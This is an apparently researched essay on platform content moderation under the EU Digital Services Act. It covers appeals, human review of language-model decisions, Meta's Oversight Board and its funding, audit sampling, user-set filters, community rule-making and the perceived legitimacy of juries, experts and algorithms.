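Winning a dispute may also change nothing. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports figures from User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin. At TikTok, the content ended up as User Rights recommended in nearly 90% of cases. At Meta's platforms the figure was around 13%, and fewer than 7% of the people who complained about them got what they wanted. Eder and Russo work for User Rights and their co-authors for a company that sells moderation software, so both have an interest in a larger dispute system. Those interests don't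 easily explain so wide a gap, though, and TikTok's record suggests that a large platform can comply if it chooses to.

People who report abuse can also challenge a platform's decision to leave a post up, but winning may not get the post removed. *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* (Hughes, 2026) describes more than 1,000 disputes that three campaign groups brought over posts that platforms had left up. Appeals Centre Europe, which Hughes runs, overruled the platforms in 68% of the disputes it reviewed, but most of the posts it ruled against were still online. The German organisation HateAid (2025) found that platforms removed only about half of the illegal content it reported, even though it complained and in many cases went to a dispute body.

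### Does a human reviewer correct the machine?

The Digital Services Act requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints, and bans platforms from making those decisions "solely" by automated means. It does not specify how much of the review a person must do. A reviewer who reads the user's post and explanation clearly satisfies the rule. One who approves a model's decisions in batches of 500 might also satisfy it, at least formally. *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (European Parliament, 2026) is a parliamentary question to the Commission about how it enforces the ban.

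Having people review every complaint would take fewer staff than the volume suggests, which makes cost a weaker excuse for not doing it. TikTok received 15.4 million complaints in the half-year. Spending one minute on each would take about 257,000 hours, so it would need roughly 175 people working eight-hour shifts every day. A minute is enough to review a short comment, but a ten-minute video in Hungarian would take longer.

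A brief human review may do little good if the reviewer already knows what the model decided. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), Hope Schroeder, Deb Roy and Jad Kabbara gave 410 people a subjective labelling task, some with a language model's suggestions and some without. People who saw the suggestions were no faster but more confident, and they adopted the suggestions so often that the overall distribution of labels changed. Language models also scored higher when they were graded against these assisted labels. A platform that shows reviewers its model's decision and then uses their decisions as reference labels would therefore overestimate how good the model is.

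Explanations of moderation decisions can mislead people. Han Wang, Ming Shan Hee and colleagues asked 2,400 people to assess GPT-3's explanations of why posts were or were not hateful (*Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, 2023). People found the explanations fluent and persuasive, and the researchers warn that this can lead them to misjudge the posts. GPT-3 is long out of date, but newer models write more persuasively, and the reason a model gives may not be the real one.

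Agostina Calabrese and colleagues (2024) tested explanations on professional moderators in *Explainability and Hate Speech*. The moderators often ignored generic explanations, but structured ones, which linked parts of the post to parts of the policy, cut their decision time by 7.4%. The study measured speed, so it doesn't show whether the moderators also caught more of the model's mistakes.

The effort needed to correct a decision also affects how people review it. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Jacob Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people check AI suggestions in a task unrelated to moderation. Those who had to correct each error they flagged accepted more wrong suggestions than those who did not. A moderation review system has the same design fault if upholding a removal takes one click and reversing it takes a written justification.

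A reviewer who defers to the model also makes its original decisions look more accurate. Suppose users appeal 1,000 removals, 300 of them mistaken. A reviewer working independently restores 240 of the 300 and wrongly restores 70 of the other 700, a reversal rate of 31%. If the same reviewer accepts the model's decision half the time, the rate falls to about 16%. The platform could then report that its AI had become twice as reliable, even though the original decisions were no better and 120 more people had lost valid appeals.

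Not every appeal necessarily needs a human reviewer. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to help when the people were better than the AI and to hurt when they were worse. If Meta's systems do outperform its reviewers, having people routinely confirm the systems' decisions could add errors.

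A human reviewer is most useful with information the model lacked, such as the user's explanation, the rest of the post or knowledge of local slang. The platform can hide the model's verdict until the reviewer has made a decision, and include cases with known errors to check whether reviewers notice them. *To Trust or to Think* (Zana Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) found that designs that made people think before accepting an AI's advice reduced overreliance on it, though people liked them least. In Google's trial, highlighting words raised raters' precision and recall, which suggests that showing reviewers where to look is safer than telling them what to conclude.

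### The Oversight Board and its limits

If Instagram rejects her appeal, the woman can apply to the Oversight Board, which takes cases from anywhere in the world. Wong and Floridi describe how it works in *Meta's Oversight Board* (2022). Board members choose the cases, a panel of five considers each one, and a majority of the whole Board must approve the decision. Meta then has to restore or remove the post unless doing so could break the law. The Board can also recommend changes to Meta's rules. Meta must respond within 60 days but can refuse.

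A user who appeals to Meta's Oversight Board has a tiny chance of being heard. The Board received over a million appeals in little more than its first year, and Wong and Floridi count 27 decisions in 2021. It overturned Meta in 20 of them, which shows some independence but is a poor measure of Meta's usual accuracy, since the Board deliberately picks difficult and important cases.

An Oversight Board ruling can affect other users' posts, but Meta decides whether it does. As of 2022, Meta applied past rulings only to remove matching content, never to restore it, so when the Board overturned a removal, a user whose identical post had been taken down a week earlier did not get it back.

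The Oversight Board's recommendations reach further than its rulings on individual cases. Meta had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025, according to Turner's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (2026). MediaPost reports in *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* that Meta has implemented about 75% of the recommendations. That percentage counts every change equally, whether it is a clearer notification or the end of a ban.

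The Oversight Board's advice led Meta to change its rule on the word "shaheed". Meta had treated the word as praise whenever a user applied it to someone on the company's list of dangerous individuals. But "shaheed" has several meanings, and people also use it for victims of accidents and attacks, or when reporting a death. The word led to more removals than any other word or phrase on Meta's platforms. Meta's staff tried to revise the rule in 2020 but could not agree, so the company asked the Board for advice in early 2023. In March 2024 the Board advised Meta to remove such posts only if they also contained a sign of violence, such as a picture of a weapon, or broke another rule. Meta agreed that July to drop the blanket ban.

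Any number of individual appeals could have left the old rule unchanged. A news report that called a dead militant "shaheed" did break the rule, so a careful reviewer would have upheld the removal every time. Changing the rule required a body that could say the rule itself was wrong, and it required Meta to ask for that body's opinion and accept it.

### The first case about a banned account

Meta's control over which cases the Oversight Board hears was even clearer in June 2026, when the Board decided its first case about a ban. The Board's charter does not let banned users appeal to it, and Meta chose and referred the case. The account had threatened a journalist with bullseye pictures and was unlikely to attract much sympathy. The Board upheld the permanent ban.

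The Board received more than 750 public comments that met its terms, most of them off topic. People wrote that Meta had banned them without an explanation they could understand, often over child exploitation content they said they had never posted. Some said that Meta rejected their appeals within moments. These accounts are one-sided and the Board could not check them, but it treated them as a reason to examine the whole process.

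It found the rules hard to follow and in one place contradictory. Meta stated on one page that a 30-day restriction on creating content could follow five strikes, and on another that it could follow ten. The penalties were also poorly matched to the offence. Instagram had restricted this account ten times before the ban, each time by stopping it from broadcasting live, although the account's violations were ordinary posts. Many users would not notice this penalty, since live broadcasting requires more than 1,000 followers.

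The Board set out principles for all social media companies. Users should get detailed reasons for a decision, including the role of automation, and be able to argue their case in writing. The Board reasoned that an appeal is not effective if it puts the same decision through the same automated process with the same inputs. It wanted companies to prioritize human review in borderline cases, especially where a single violation can end an account.

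The Board made no formal recommendations because the case was a pilot, so Meta's 60-day duty to respond did not apply in the usual way. MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* reports that Meta welcomed the decision and noted that the Board had upheld the ban. It was unclear whether Meta would change much, according to Engadget's *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling*. The Board expects to make formal recommendations in later account cases.

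### Overseeing language models on Meta's money

The Board has been cautiously positive about Meta's move to language models. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, March 2026), the Board's four co-chairs welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals and better coverage of neglected languages. They worried about sarcasm, coded language, bias and fast-moving crises, and about models in effect deciding what people may say without human rights at their core. They called for regular audits of actual performance and urged Meta to publish its test results for different cultures and conflict zones.

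In October, the Oversight Board opened an inquiry into language models. It asked for public comments on when a model should pass a case to a person, how appeals should work, and how to test and audit the systems. The inquiry will draw on early access to Meta's new system, which gives the Board knowledge that no outside researcher has, but the access is confidential. If the Board finds that the system performs badly in Arabic, for example, it may be able to publish that conclusion but not the numbers needed to check it.

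The Oversight Board's money also comes from Meta. The company pays into an irrevocable trust, so it cannot take money back over a decision it dislikes, but it can decline to give more. Meta committed $130 million at the start and another $150 million in 2022. In May 2026, Carozza's *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* announced enough to keep the Board running through 2028. MediaPost, citing Reuters, put the new sum at $13 million.

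Meta has told Oversight Board members that it may stop funding the Board after 2028, according to Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board*, whose sources also described a reduced budget, expected layoffs and fewer referrals from Meta. The Board has taken steps towards working for other companies, which could make it less dependent on Meta. Meta had so far declined to go along with the plan, according to GigaLaw's *Meta's Oversight Board Considering Changes Based on AI*, which summarised an Engadget report from April 2026. Appeals Centre Europe is also linked to Meta's funding because it started with a grant from the Board's trust, as the Stanford Center for Internet and Society notes, but it now receives fees from platforms as well.

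None of this shows that Meta has bought any decision, and the Oversight Board has often ruled against the company. The danger is that a company can let the body that oversees it shrink without defying any of its rulings.

### Can appeals repair a system?

In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022), the legal scholar Evelyn Douek argues that the most important moderation decisions on a large platform come before anyone judges a post, when the company sets a threshold, divides its staff between languages or decides what its software should look for. Users receive no notice of these decisions, so they cannot appeal against them. Douek argues that lawmakers wrongly picture moderation as a huge number of small trials, in which somebody judges a post and the speaker can appeal.

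Language models strengthen the argument for looking beyond individual appeals. Suppose a badly worded prompt causes a platform to wrongly remove 10,000 posts. If users appeal 5% of the removals and win 80% of those appeals, the platform restores 400 posts and leaves 9,600 down. Correcting the prompt and rerunning the model on every post it removed could restore nearly all 10,000. Appeals also favour people with the time and confidence to complain, and don't help users who never learn that the platform has hidden their posts.

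Douek would therefore put less weight on individual appeals and more on how companies organise the work. Douek proposes separating the people who enforce the rules from those responsible for growth or government relations. Companies would also have to disclose outside pressure on their decisions, and plan and report on how they find and correct their own errors. Douek does not oppose bodies like the Oversight Board. Wong and Floridi note that, in earlier work, Douek valued the Board for making a company give public reasons for its rules, and defended its non-binding recommendations as better suited to disputes in which rights conflict.

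The case for individual due process is strongest where the penalty is severe. A system that is right about 99% of the accounts it bans for child exploitation might pass an audit, but a teacher in the other 1% still needs somebody to look at the evidence and withdraw the accusation. Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue more broadly in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021) that people should be able to challenge significant decisions that AI makes about them, partly out of respect for the person and partly because challenges expose errors.

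Appeals expose moderation mistakes. Nearly every appeal over the Colombian police cartoon succeeded, which gave Meta's engineers a warning. Explaining removals may also improve users' behaviour. In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (2019), Shagun Jhaver, Amy Bruckman and Eric Gilbert studied 32 million Reddit posts and found that explanations were associated with fewer later removals, though such a study cannot prove that the explanations were the cause.

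The two approaches are largely compatible, but they compete for the same budget. A platform should pay for a proper hearing whenever it permanently bans a user or reports one to the police. A quick appeal is enough for a hidden joke, and further staff time is probably better spent finding out why the system hides such jokes. A circuit breaker like the one Meta uses for matching images would also let people who did not complain benefit from other users' complaints.

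### What an outside check would involve

EU law requires the largest platforms to have an independent audit every year. The platform chooses and pays the auditor, usually a large accounting or consulting firm. An auditor can confirm that a complaints system exists and that staff follow the written procedure without determining whether the decisions are right.

To test the decisions, an auditor needs a random sample of them, along with the posts, and people outside the company to label them. The sample can be fairly small. To estimate a proportion p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, the auditor needs about

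n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

If precision is around 90% and the auditor wants to know it to within three percentage points, they need a sample of about 385 removals. Doing this for five policies in each of the EU's 24 official languages would take about 46,000 removals. If three people each spent two minutes on every removal, the work would take roughly 4,600 hours, or less than three years for one person, which Meta could easily afford.

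Missed violations take more work to find. If one post in 1,000 breaks a rule, a random sample would need about 385,000 posts to include 385 violations. An auditor can reduce the work by using a different model to pick out suspicious posts and sampling those more heavily. If that model marks 10,000 of a million posts that the platform left up, and 50 of 500 sampled from the marked posts are violations, the marked posts probably contain about 1,000 violations. The auditor still has to sample from the other 990,000 posts, because a rate of even one violation in 5,000 would mean that both models had missed about 200 more.

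Dispute bodies' decisions can suggest what an auditor should look for, such as abuse of Roma people, but they cannot replace such a sample. Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with platforms in 70% of the cases it reviewed about reported hate speech left online, but campaign groups had picked many of those posts because they thought the platform was wrong.

Auditors also need test posts that the platform has not seen, since a company could train its model on a public set. These posts should include pairs that differ only in the group they mention, and auditors should rerun the test whenever the model, prompt or threshold changes.

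Researchers outside the audit firms could do much of this work if they had access. The Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to certain internal data, and a procedure for requesting it opened in October 2025. That month the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had not given researchers adequate access even to public data, according to the American Society of International Law. Removed posts are the hardest to obtain, because they may contain private or illegal material. A platform could keep them on its own computers and let approved researchers label them there. It could also let researchers submit invented posts to the live system and see the score, the verdict and the rule applied. It would need to limit the number of queries so that spammers could not use the same access to learn what gets through.

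## Could users, communities or the public set the standard?

An audit can show whether a platform applies its rules correctly, but the company still writes those rules. Instead, each user could choose what to see, the members of a community could make its rules, or a cross-section of the public could decide for everyone. Language models make these options more practical because they can try to apply almost any rule that someone can put into words.

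### Filters that users set

*Integrating Content Moderation Systems with Large Language Models* (Franco, Gaggi and Palazzi, 2024) proposes using language models for "personal content moderation", which lets users adjust how the platform filters other people's posts for them. Someone recovering from a car crash might write "hide pictures of road accidents, but not news about road safety". A language model needs only that sentence, whereas training a classifier would take thousands of labelled examples, which no platform would collect for one person. Under the proposal, a basic set of rules would still apply to everyone on the platform.

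Running a separate prompt for every reader is expensive. At the price Majumdar and colleagues paid for Gemini, checking 300 posts a day against one person's rule would cost about $3.70 a day. Labeling each post once and applying each reader's settings to the label is much cheaper.

On Bluesky, labelling services attach labels such as "nudity" or "rude" to posts, and each user decides whether to hide posts with a given label, see a warning first, or just see the label. Bluesky applies its own service to everyone by default, but anyone can run another, and users can subscribe to the ones they want. A group of Tamil speakers could label caste abuse, for example, without persuading Bluesky to change its policy. Bluesky opened the system to outside services in March 2024 and had 62 services by 1 May, according to *Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky* (2024).

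The main weakness is low participation. Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, note that outside moderation services reach only the people who subscribe to them. The company's default settings are the standard for everyone else.

A filter also depends on somebody labelling the post in time. In a random sample of 1,000 posts, Bluesky's own service had labelled only 22% of those that Singh and colleagues judged harmful. ModerationBench put this figure at 12%, but both estimates are based on few violations. The median delay was 7.1 seconds for the label "porn" and 8.4 days for "rude". Someone who hides rude posts will probably see many of them anyway, because the label arrives after most people have read the post. A language model could label rudeness within seconds, but it would also wrongly flag more posts. Users would have trouble noticing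 those mistakes unless the platform showed them a list of hidden posts.

Personal filters handle differences between countries well, because one person can hide a post that another wants to read. But governments can still override users' choices. Bluesky runs separate labelling services for Germany, India, Turkey, Russia and Brazil to comply with national law, and people connecting from those countries cannot switch them off. Singh and colleagues found only 115 labels from these services, compared with more than 18 million from the main service in 2025.

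### Harm to other people

A filter protects only the person who uses it. That is enough for swearing, consensual nudity or pictures of surgery, where most of the harm is to an unwilling viewer. But if somebody posts a woman's home address and urges people to visit her, she can hide the post from herself, but everyone else who sees it still learns where she lives. Hiding a post also doesn't protect someone whose intimate images it shares without consent, or people in a building it calls on others to burn down.

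Fraud harms the reader, but opt-in filters are a poor defence against it because the people most likely to switch on a scam filter are probably already wary of scams. The platform therefore has to deal with threats, fraud and privacy violations for everyone, and personal filters can replace only part of its policy.

### Rules that communities write

On Reddit, volunteers moderate thousands of communities, each with its own rules on top of the company's. *Creating Group Rules with AI* (Nayak, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research on how such rules develop. Many large communities share rules such as bans on spam, but some rules are local, such as a ban on links to Wikipedia. Volunteers often write rules by trial and error or copy them from another group. Wikipedia's editors refine their definition of vandalism by arguing about particular edits.

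Moderators often set a community's rules themselves. The technology site Slashdot let its members vote on rules, but moderators on Reddit and the streaming site Twitch often see wider participation as a risk because people might manipulate the outcome. Members who dislike a community's rules can leave it more easily than they could leave the whole platform, but outsiders whom the community targets don't have that option. Members of a group that exists to mock one woman, for example, could easily agree on a rule that allows this. Communities therefore also need a minimum standard from the platform.

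Early evidence on whether models can apply local rules was mixed. Deepak Kumar, Yousef AbuHashem and Zakir Durumeric, in *Watch Your Language* (2023), prompted a language model with the rules of 95 Reddit communities. Its median accuracy was 64% and its median precision 83%. Current models are much more capable, but some local rules depend on information outside the comment, such as whether its author has made the same complaint every day for a month.

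Models can also help write the rules. Nayak and colleagues asked 20 administrators of WhatsApp groups in India to draft rules with Meta AI, the app's built-in chatbot, and then showed them mock-ups of a system that would monitor messages and suggest new rules. Administrators of large, formal groups, such as those for university courses, liked having a fairly complete draft that covered problems they had overlooked. Those who ran groups of friends or relatives mostly found formal rules unnecessary or even disruptive, since they kept order through personal relationships. Many participants also wanted ordinary members to have a say, not only the administrator. The researchers recruited their small sample partly through acquaintances. Nobody used the monitoring system in a real group, so the study doesn't show whether it would work.

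### Drafting rules from disputed cases

*PolicyCraft* takes a more democratic approach. Suppose a history forum is arguing about photographs of dead soldiers. A member enters the 1944 photograph of the grandfather as a case, and others vote on whether to allow it and explain why. Somebody then drafts a rule and marks which cases it would allow. If the rule forbids a photograph that most members voted to allow, the system highlights the conflict so they can reword the rule. This helps people see whether they disagree about the photograph or only about the wording. An AI assistant can suggest cases and changes to the rule.

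Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested the PolicyCraft system with 68 students in two university classes. Over three days, the students wrote rules about using generative AI in their coursework. In each class, the researchers randomly assigned some students to a simpler version without the case tools or the AI assistants.

| | Class 1, simpler version | Class 1, PolicyCraft | Class 2, simpler version | Class 2, PolicyCraft |
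|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 22 | 20 | 14 | 12 |
| Rules proposed | 31 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
| Rules with majority support | 7 | 14 | 7 | 8 |
| Share with majority support | 23% | 74% | 37% | 73% |

A rule counted as having majority support only if its upvotes exceeded its downvotes by more than half the number of students in the group. In the second class, the number of popular rules was only one higher with PolicyCraft than with the simpler version, and the main benefit of PolicyCraft was that students wrote fewer unpopular rules. Students who used PolicyCraft also said they could more easily understand why others agreed or disagreed.

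The experiment cannot separate the effect of discussing cases from the effect of the AI assistants. The students also had to take part for their grades, so the results do not show that unpaid forum members would make the same effort. Instructors and outside raters found the PolicyCraft rules clearer and more nuanced, but less concise. The extra detail might help a language model. The cases would be even more useful, because a community could check whether the model decides them as its members did.

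### Saving work without losing the argument

Neumann and colleagues worry that expertise will be lost and that rules will change to suit the model. Moderators were already adapting rules to simpler software. Nayak and colleagues cite Reddit moderators who required captions on images so that AutoMod, a bot that follows rules the moderators set, could check them.

Using a model also saves labour, and communities may not have to give up discussion to get that benefit. Only about 7% of the Reddit decisions that Alipour and colleagues studied belonged to disputes purely among human moderators. If a model could handle the other 93%, volunteers would save most of their time and still have the arguments most likely to change a rule. A model cannot identify the disputed cases perfectly, but a community could send it only posts that closely resemble ones that moderators have agreed on. Volunteers could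 also judge a random sample of the easy cases, to keep in practice and catch the model's mistakes.

AI can even increase discussion among moderators. Nayak and colleagues describe an earlier Reddit tool that flagged controversial cases for several moderators to review.

### Votes, forums and juries

Involving the users of a whole platform is much harder. Facebook once let its users vote on changes to its governing documents, but the result was binding only if 30% of users voted. In December 2012 it held a vote on changes that included ending these votes. About 670,000 people voted, and 88% of them opposed the changes. But Facebook had around a billion users, so turnout was below 0.1%, and the company adopted the changes.

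A deliberative forum avoids the turnout problem by inviting a sample of people chosen to resemble the population. Participants read background material, discuss the issue in small groups, question experts and then give their views. In December 2022 Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held such a forum on bullying in virtual reality, with more than 6,000 people from 32 countries. Meta chose the subject and did not have to follow the participants' recommendations.

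In a digital jury, a small group of users decides particular cases. Such juries already operate in China, on Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, and the social network Weibo. For *Digital Jurors*, Yu (2025) interviewed 15 people who had served on them. The jurors had a sense of civic duty, but the system partly turned moderation into entertainment or small unpaid tasks. Yu argues that the juries have limited democratic legitimacy because they leave out important parts of a real jury trial, such as deliberation.

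The size of a jury affects how well it represents the public. Suppose 60% of users would keep a post up, and each juror is a random user who votes independently. A jury of three would vote to remove the post 35% of the time. A jury of 30 would do so about 10% of the time and tie another 8% of the time. A jury of 3,000 would almost certainly match the majority's view.

A larger jury does not protect a minority from that majority, though. If a group makes up 2% of users, a random jury of 30 has a 55% chance of including none of its members. A jury of 3,000 would include about 60 of them, but the other 2,940 could outvote them. Reserving seats for the people a post targets, as jury learning allows, ensures that the jury includes them, but somebody has to decide how many seats they get.

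Strangers may also care less about a danger they do not face. *Hybrid Moderation in Practice* (Barnoy, 2026) compared how 863 users, an AI-assisted system and professional moderators judged ten uncivil comments from AOL's website. The users would have left comments up in 66% of their decisions, while the professionals approved half of the comments. For the two examples of doxxing, or exposing someone's private information, users would have left the comment up 84% of the time. They saw only the text, without the thread or the category, so some may not have realised that a comment exposed anybody. Two comments are too few for a general conclusion, and the company that moderates the site designed and ran the survey. The result is still a reason not to leave private people's safety to a popular vote.

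### Which process do people accept?

For *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (2022), Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues asked 93 American Facebook users each to rate four decisions about controversial posts. They randomly varied both the outcome and who had supposedly made the decision: a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. They combined answers about trust, fairness and authority into a legitimacy score from 5 to 25.

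Expert panels scored 1.8 points higher than algorithms and 1.7 higher than juries. But each step up the researchers' scale of agreement with the outcome raised the score by about 1.9 points, so agreeing one step more with a decision mattered about as much as having experts make it instead of an algorithm. When participants compared the four processes directly, 51% called the algorithm the most impartial, but only 30% called it the most trustworthy.

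Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, therefore told participants to suppose that they disagreed with the decision. In 2023 they asked a nationally representative sample of 3,000 Americans to rate different ways of deciding whether online content was harmfully misleading. These are some of the averages on a seven-point scale:

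| Who decides | Legitimacy |
|---|---|
| Representative jury of 30 who pass a knowledge test and discuss the content | 4.21 |
| Three experts on the subject, without discussion | 4.17 |
| Representative jury of three, without a test or discussion | 3.45 |
| Three users of the platform, without a test or discussion | 3.15 |
| Computer algorithm | 2.97 |
| Head of the company | 2.79 |
| Coin flip | 2.78 |

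The algorithm scored only 0.19 points above a coin flip on perceived legitimacy. A well-designed jury of ordinary people scored as high as the experts and more than three-quarters of a point above a basic jury. Republicans preferred the best lay juries to the best expert panels, while Democrats preferred the experts. Increasing a jury from 30 people to 3,000 did not make it seem more legitimate, although a larger jury would represent the public more accurately.

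The participants saw no actual posts or decisions, and the survey covered only misleading content. They may also have taken "computer algorithm" to mean something cruder than a current language model. Barr's *Tackling Misleading Incivility Online* also reports a preference for people over AI. But who decides may matter less in other countries. *Under what conditions do social media users perceive borderline content moderation as more legitimate?*, a survey experiment with 304 TikTok users in Indonesia and 303 in Pakistan, found that agreement with the outcome again had the most consistent effect. It made little difference whether the decision came from an algorithm, a human moderator, a government agency or a civil society group. Being able to contest an algorithm's decision did not reconcile people to outcomes they disliked, as such decisions scored highest when users agreed with them and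 much lower when they did not.

Users may also expect different things from volunteer moderators and companies. In an experiment with 200 American users of Reddit and Twitter, *Content Moderation Justice and Fairness on Social Media* (2024) found that participants thought punishing illegal behaviour was fairer on a platform moderated by a company than on one moderated by its users. That supports leaving the most serious cases to the company, even where a community writes its own rules.

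### What people in different countries want removed

A worldwide panel would agree on some things. TUM's *Majority support moderation on social media platforms* (2025) describes a survey that the Technical University of Munich and the University of Oxford ran in ten countries in late 2024. Overall, 79% of respondents wanted platforms to remove incitement to violence. The share was 63% in the United States and 86% in Germany, Brazil and Slovakia. Respondents were divided on who should be mainly responsible for making social media safe, with 35% choosing the platforms, 31% individual citizens and 30% governments.

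In *Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences*, Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues (2026) showed 13,475 survey respondents a post that called its targets "filthy animals" and demanded their punishment. Of the respondents, 72% supported removing the post or suspending its author, 21% preferred a warning label or reduced reach, and 7% would have done nothing. Support for removal or suspension ranged from 56% in the United States to 82% in France.

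National rules would still leave many people living under a standard they reject, because divisions within some countries were about as large as that 26-point gap between countries. In the United States and Sweden, people near the "protection from harm" end of a scale were 30 points more likely to support removal or suspension than those near the "free speech" end. This difference was smallest in Slovakia, at 11 points.

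The results also show that a majority vote could have banned a post attacking one group while allowing the same words about another. When the post attacked someone because of their gender, 48% of Americans wanted the platform to remove it or suspend its author. About 60% did when it attacked someone because of their ethnicity or sexual orientation.

Theocharis and colleagues chose an extreme post, so people would probably disagree more about jokes, quotations or religious satire. Answers also depend on whether people are asked about free speech in general or about specific kinds of speech. Skaaning and Krishnarajan (2025), in *Who in The World Supports Free Speech?*, found high support for free speech in the abstract in most of 33 countries, but less support for allowing statements that offend minorities or the respondent's own religion. A panel that discussed only principles might endorse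 a rule that its members would reject once they saw which posts it allowed.

### From the jury's decisions to the model's

Juries cannot judge every post. Eight social networks report 3.4 million moderation decisions to the EU every day. If 30 jurors each spent one minute on every decision, their combined work would take 1.7 million hours a day. Juries and panels can realistically decide only a sample of cases, and a model or a large staff has to apply their standard to the rest.

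To check that a model applies a jury's standard faithfully, a platform could have the jury decide 500 cases, put 100 of them in the prompt and test the model on the other 400. If the model matched the jury on 90% of the test cases, the margin of error would be about three percentage points. A different jury would not decide every case the same way, so perfect agreement is not a reasonable target. If two juries agree on 88% of cases, a model that agrees with each of them on 88% is following the standard about as closely as another jury would.

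The platform would need to repeat the test for each language, and separately for posts about small groups, because those posts would barely affect the average. When the model and the jury disagreed, the jurors' written reasons would help show whether the model had misapplied the rule or the rule was worded in a way that didn't match what the jurors meant.

Whoever chooses the cases also has a lot of influence. If a company never shows a jury any caste abuse, the jury cannot object that the policy ignores it. A fairer selection would include random samples of both removed posts and posts left up, along with cases nominated by users, researchers and the groups most often targeted.
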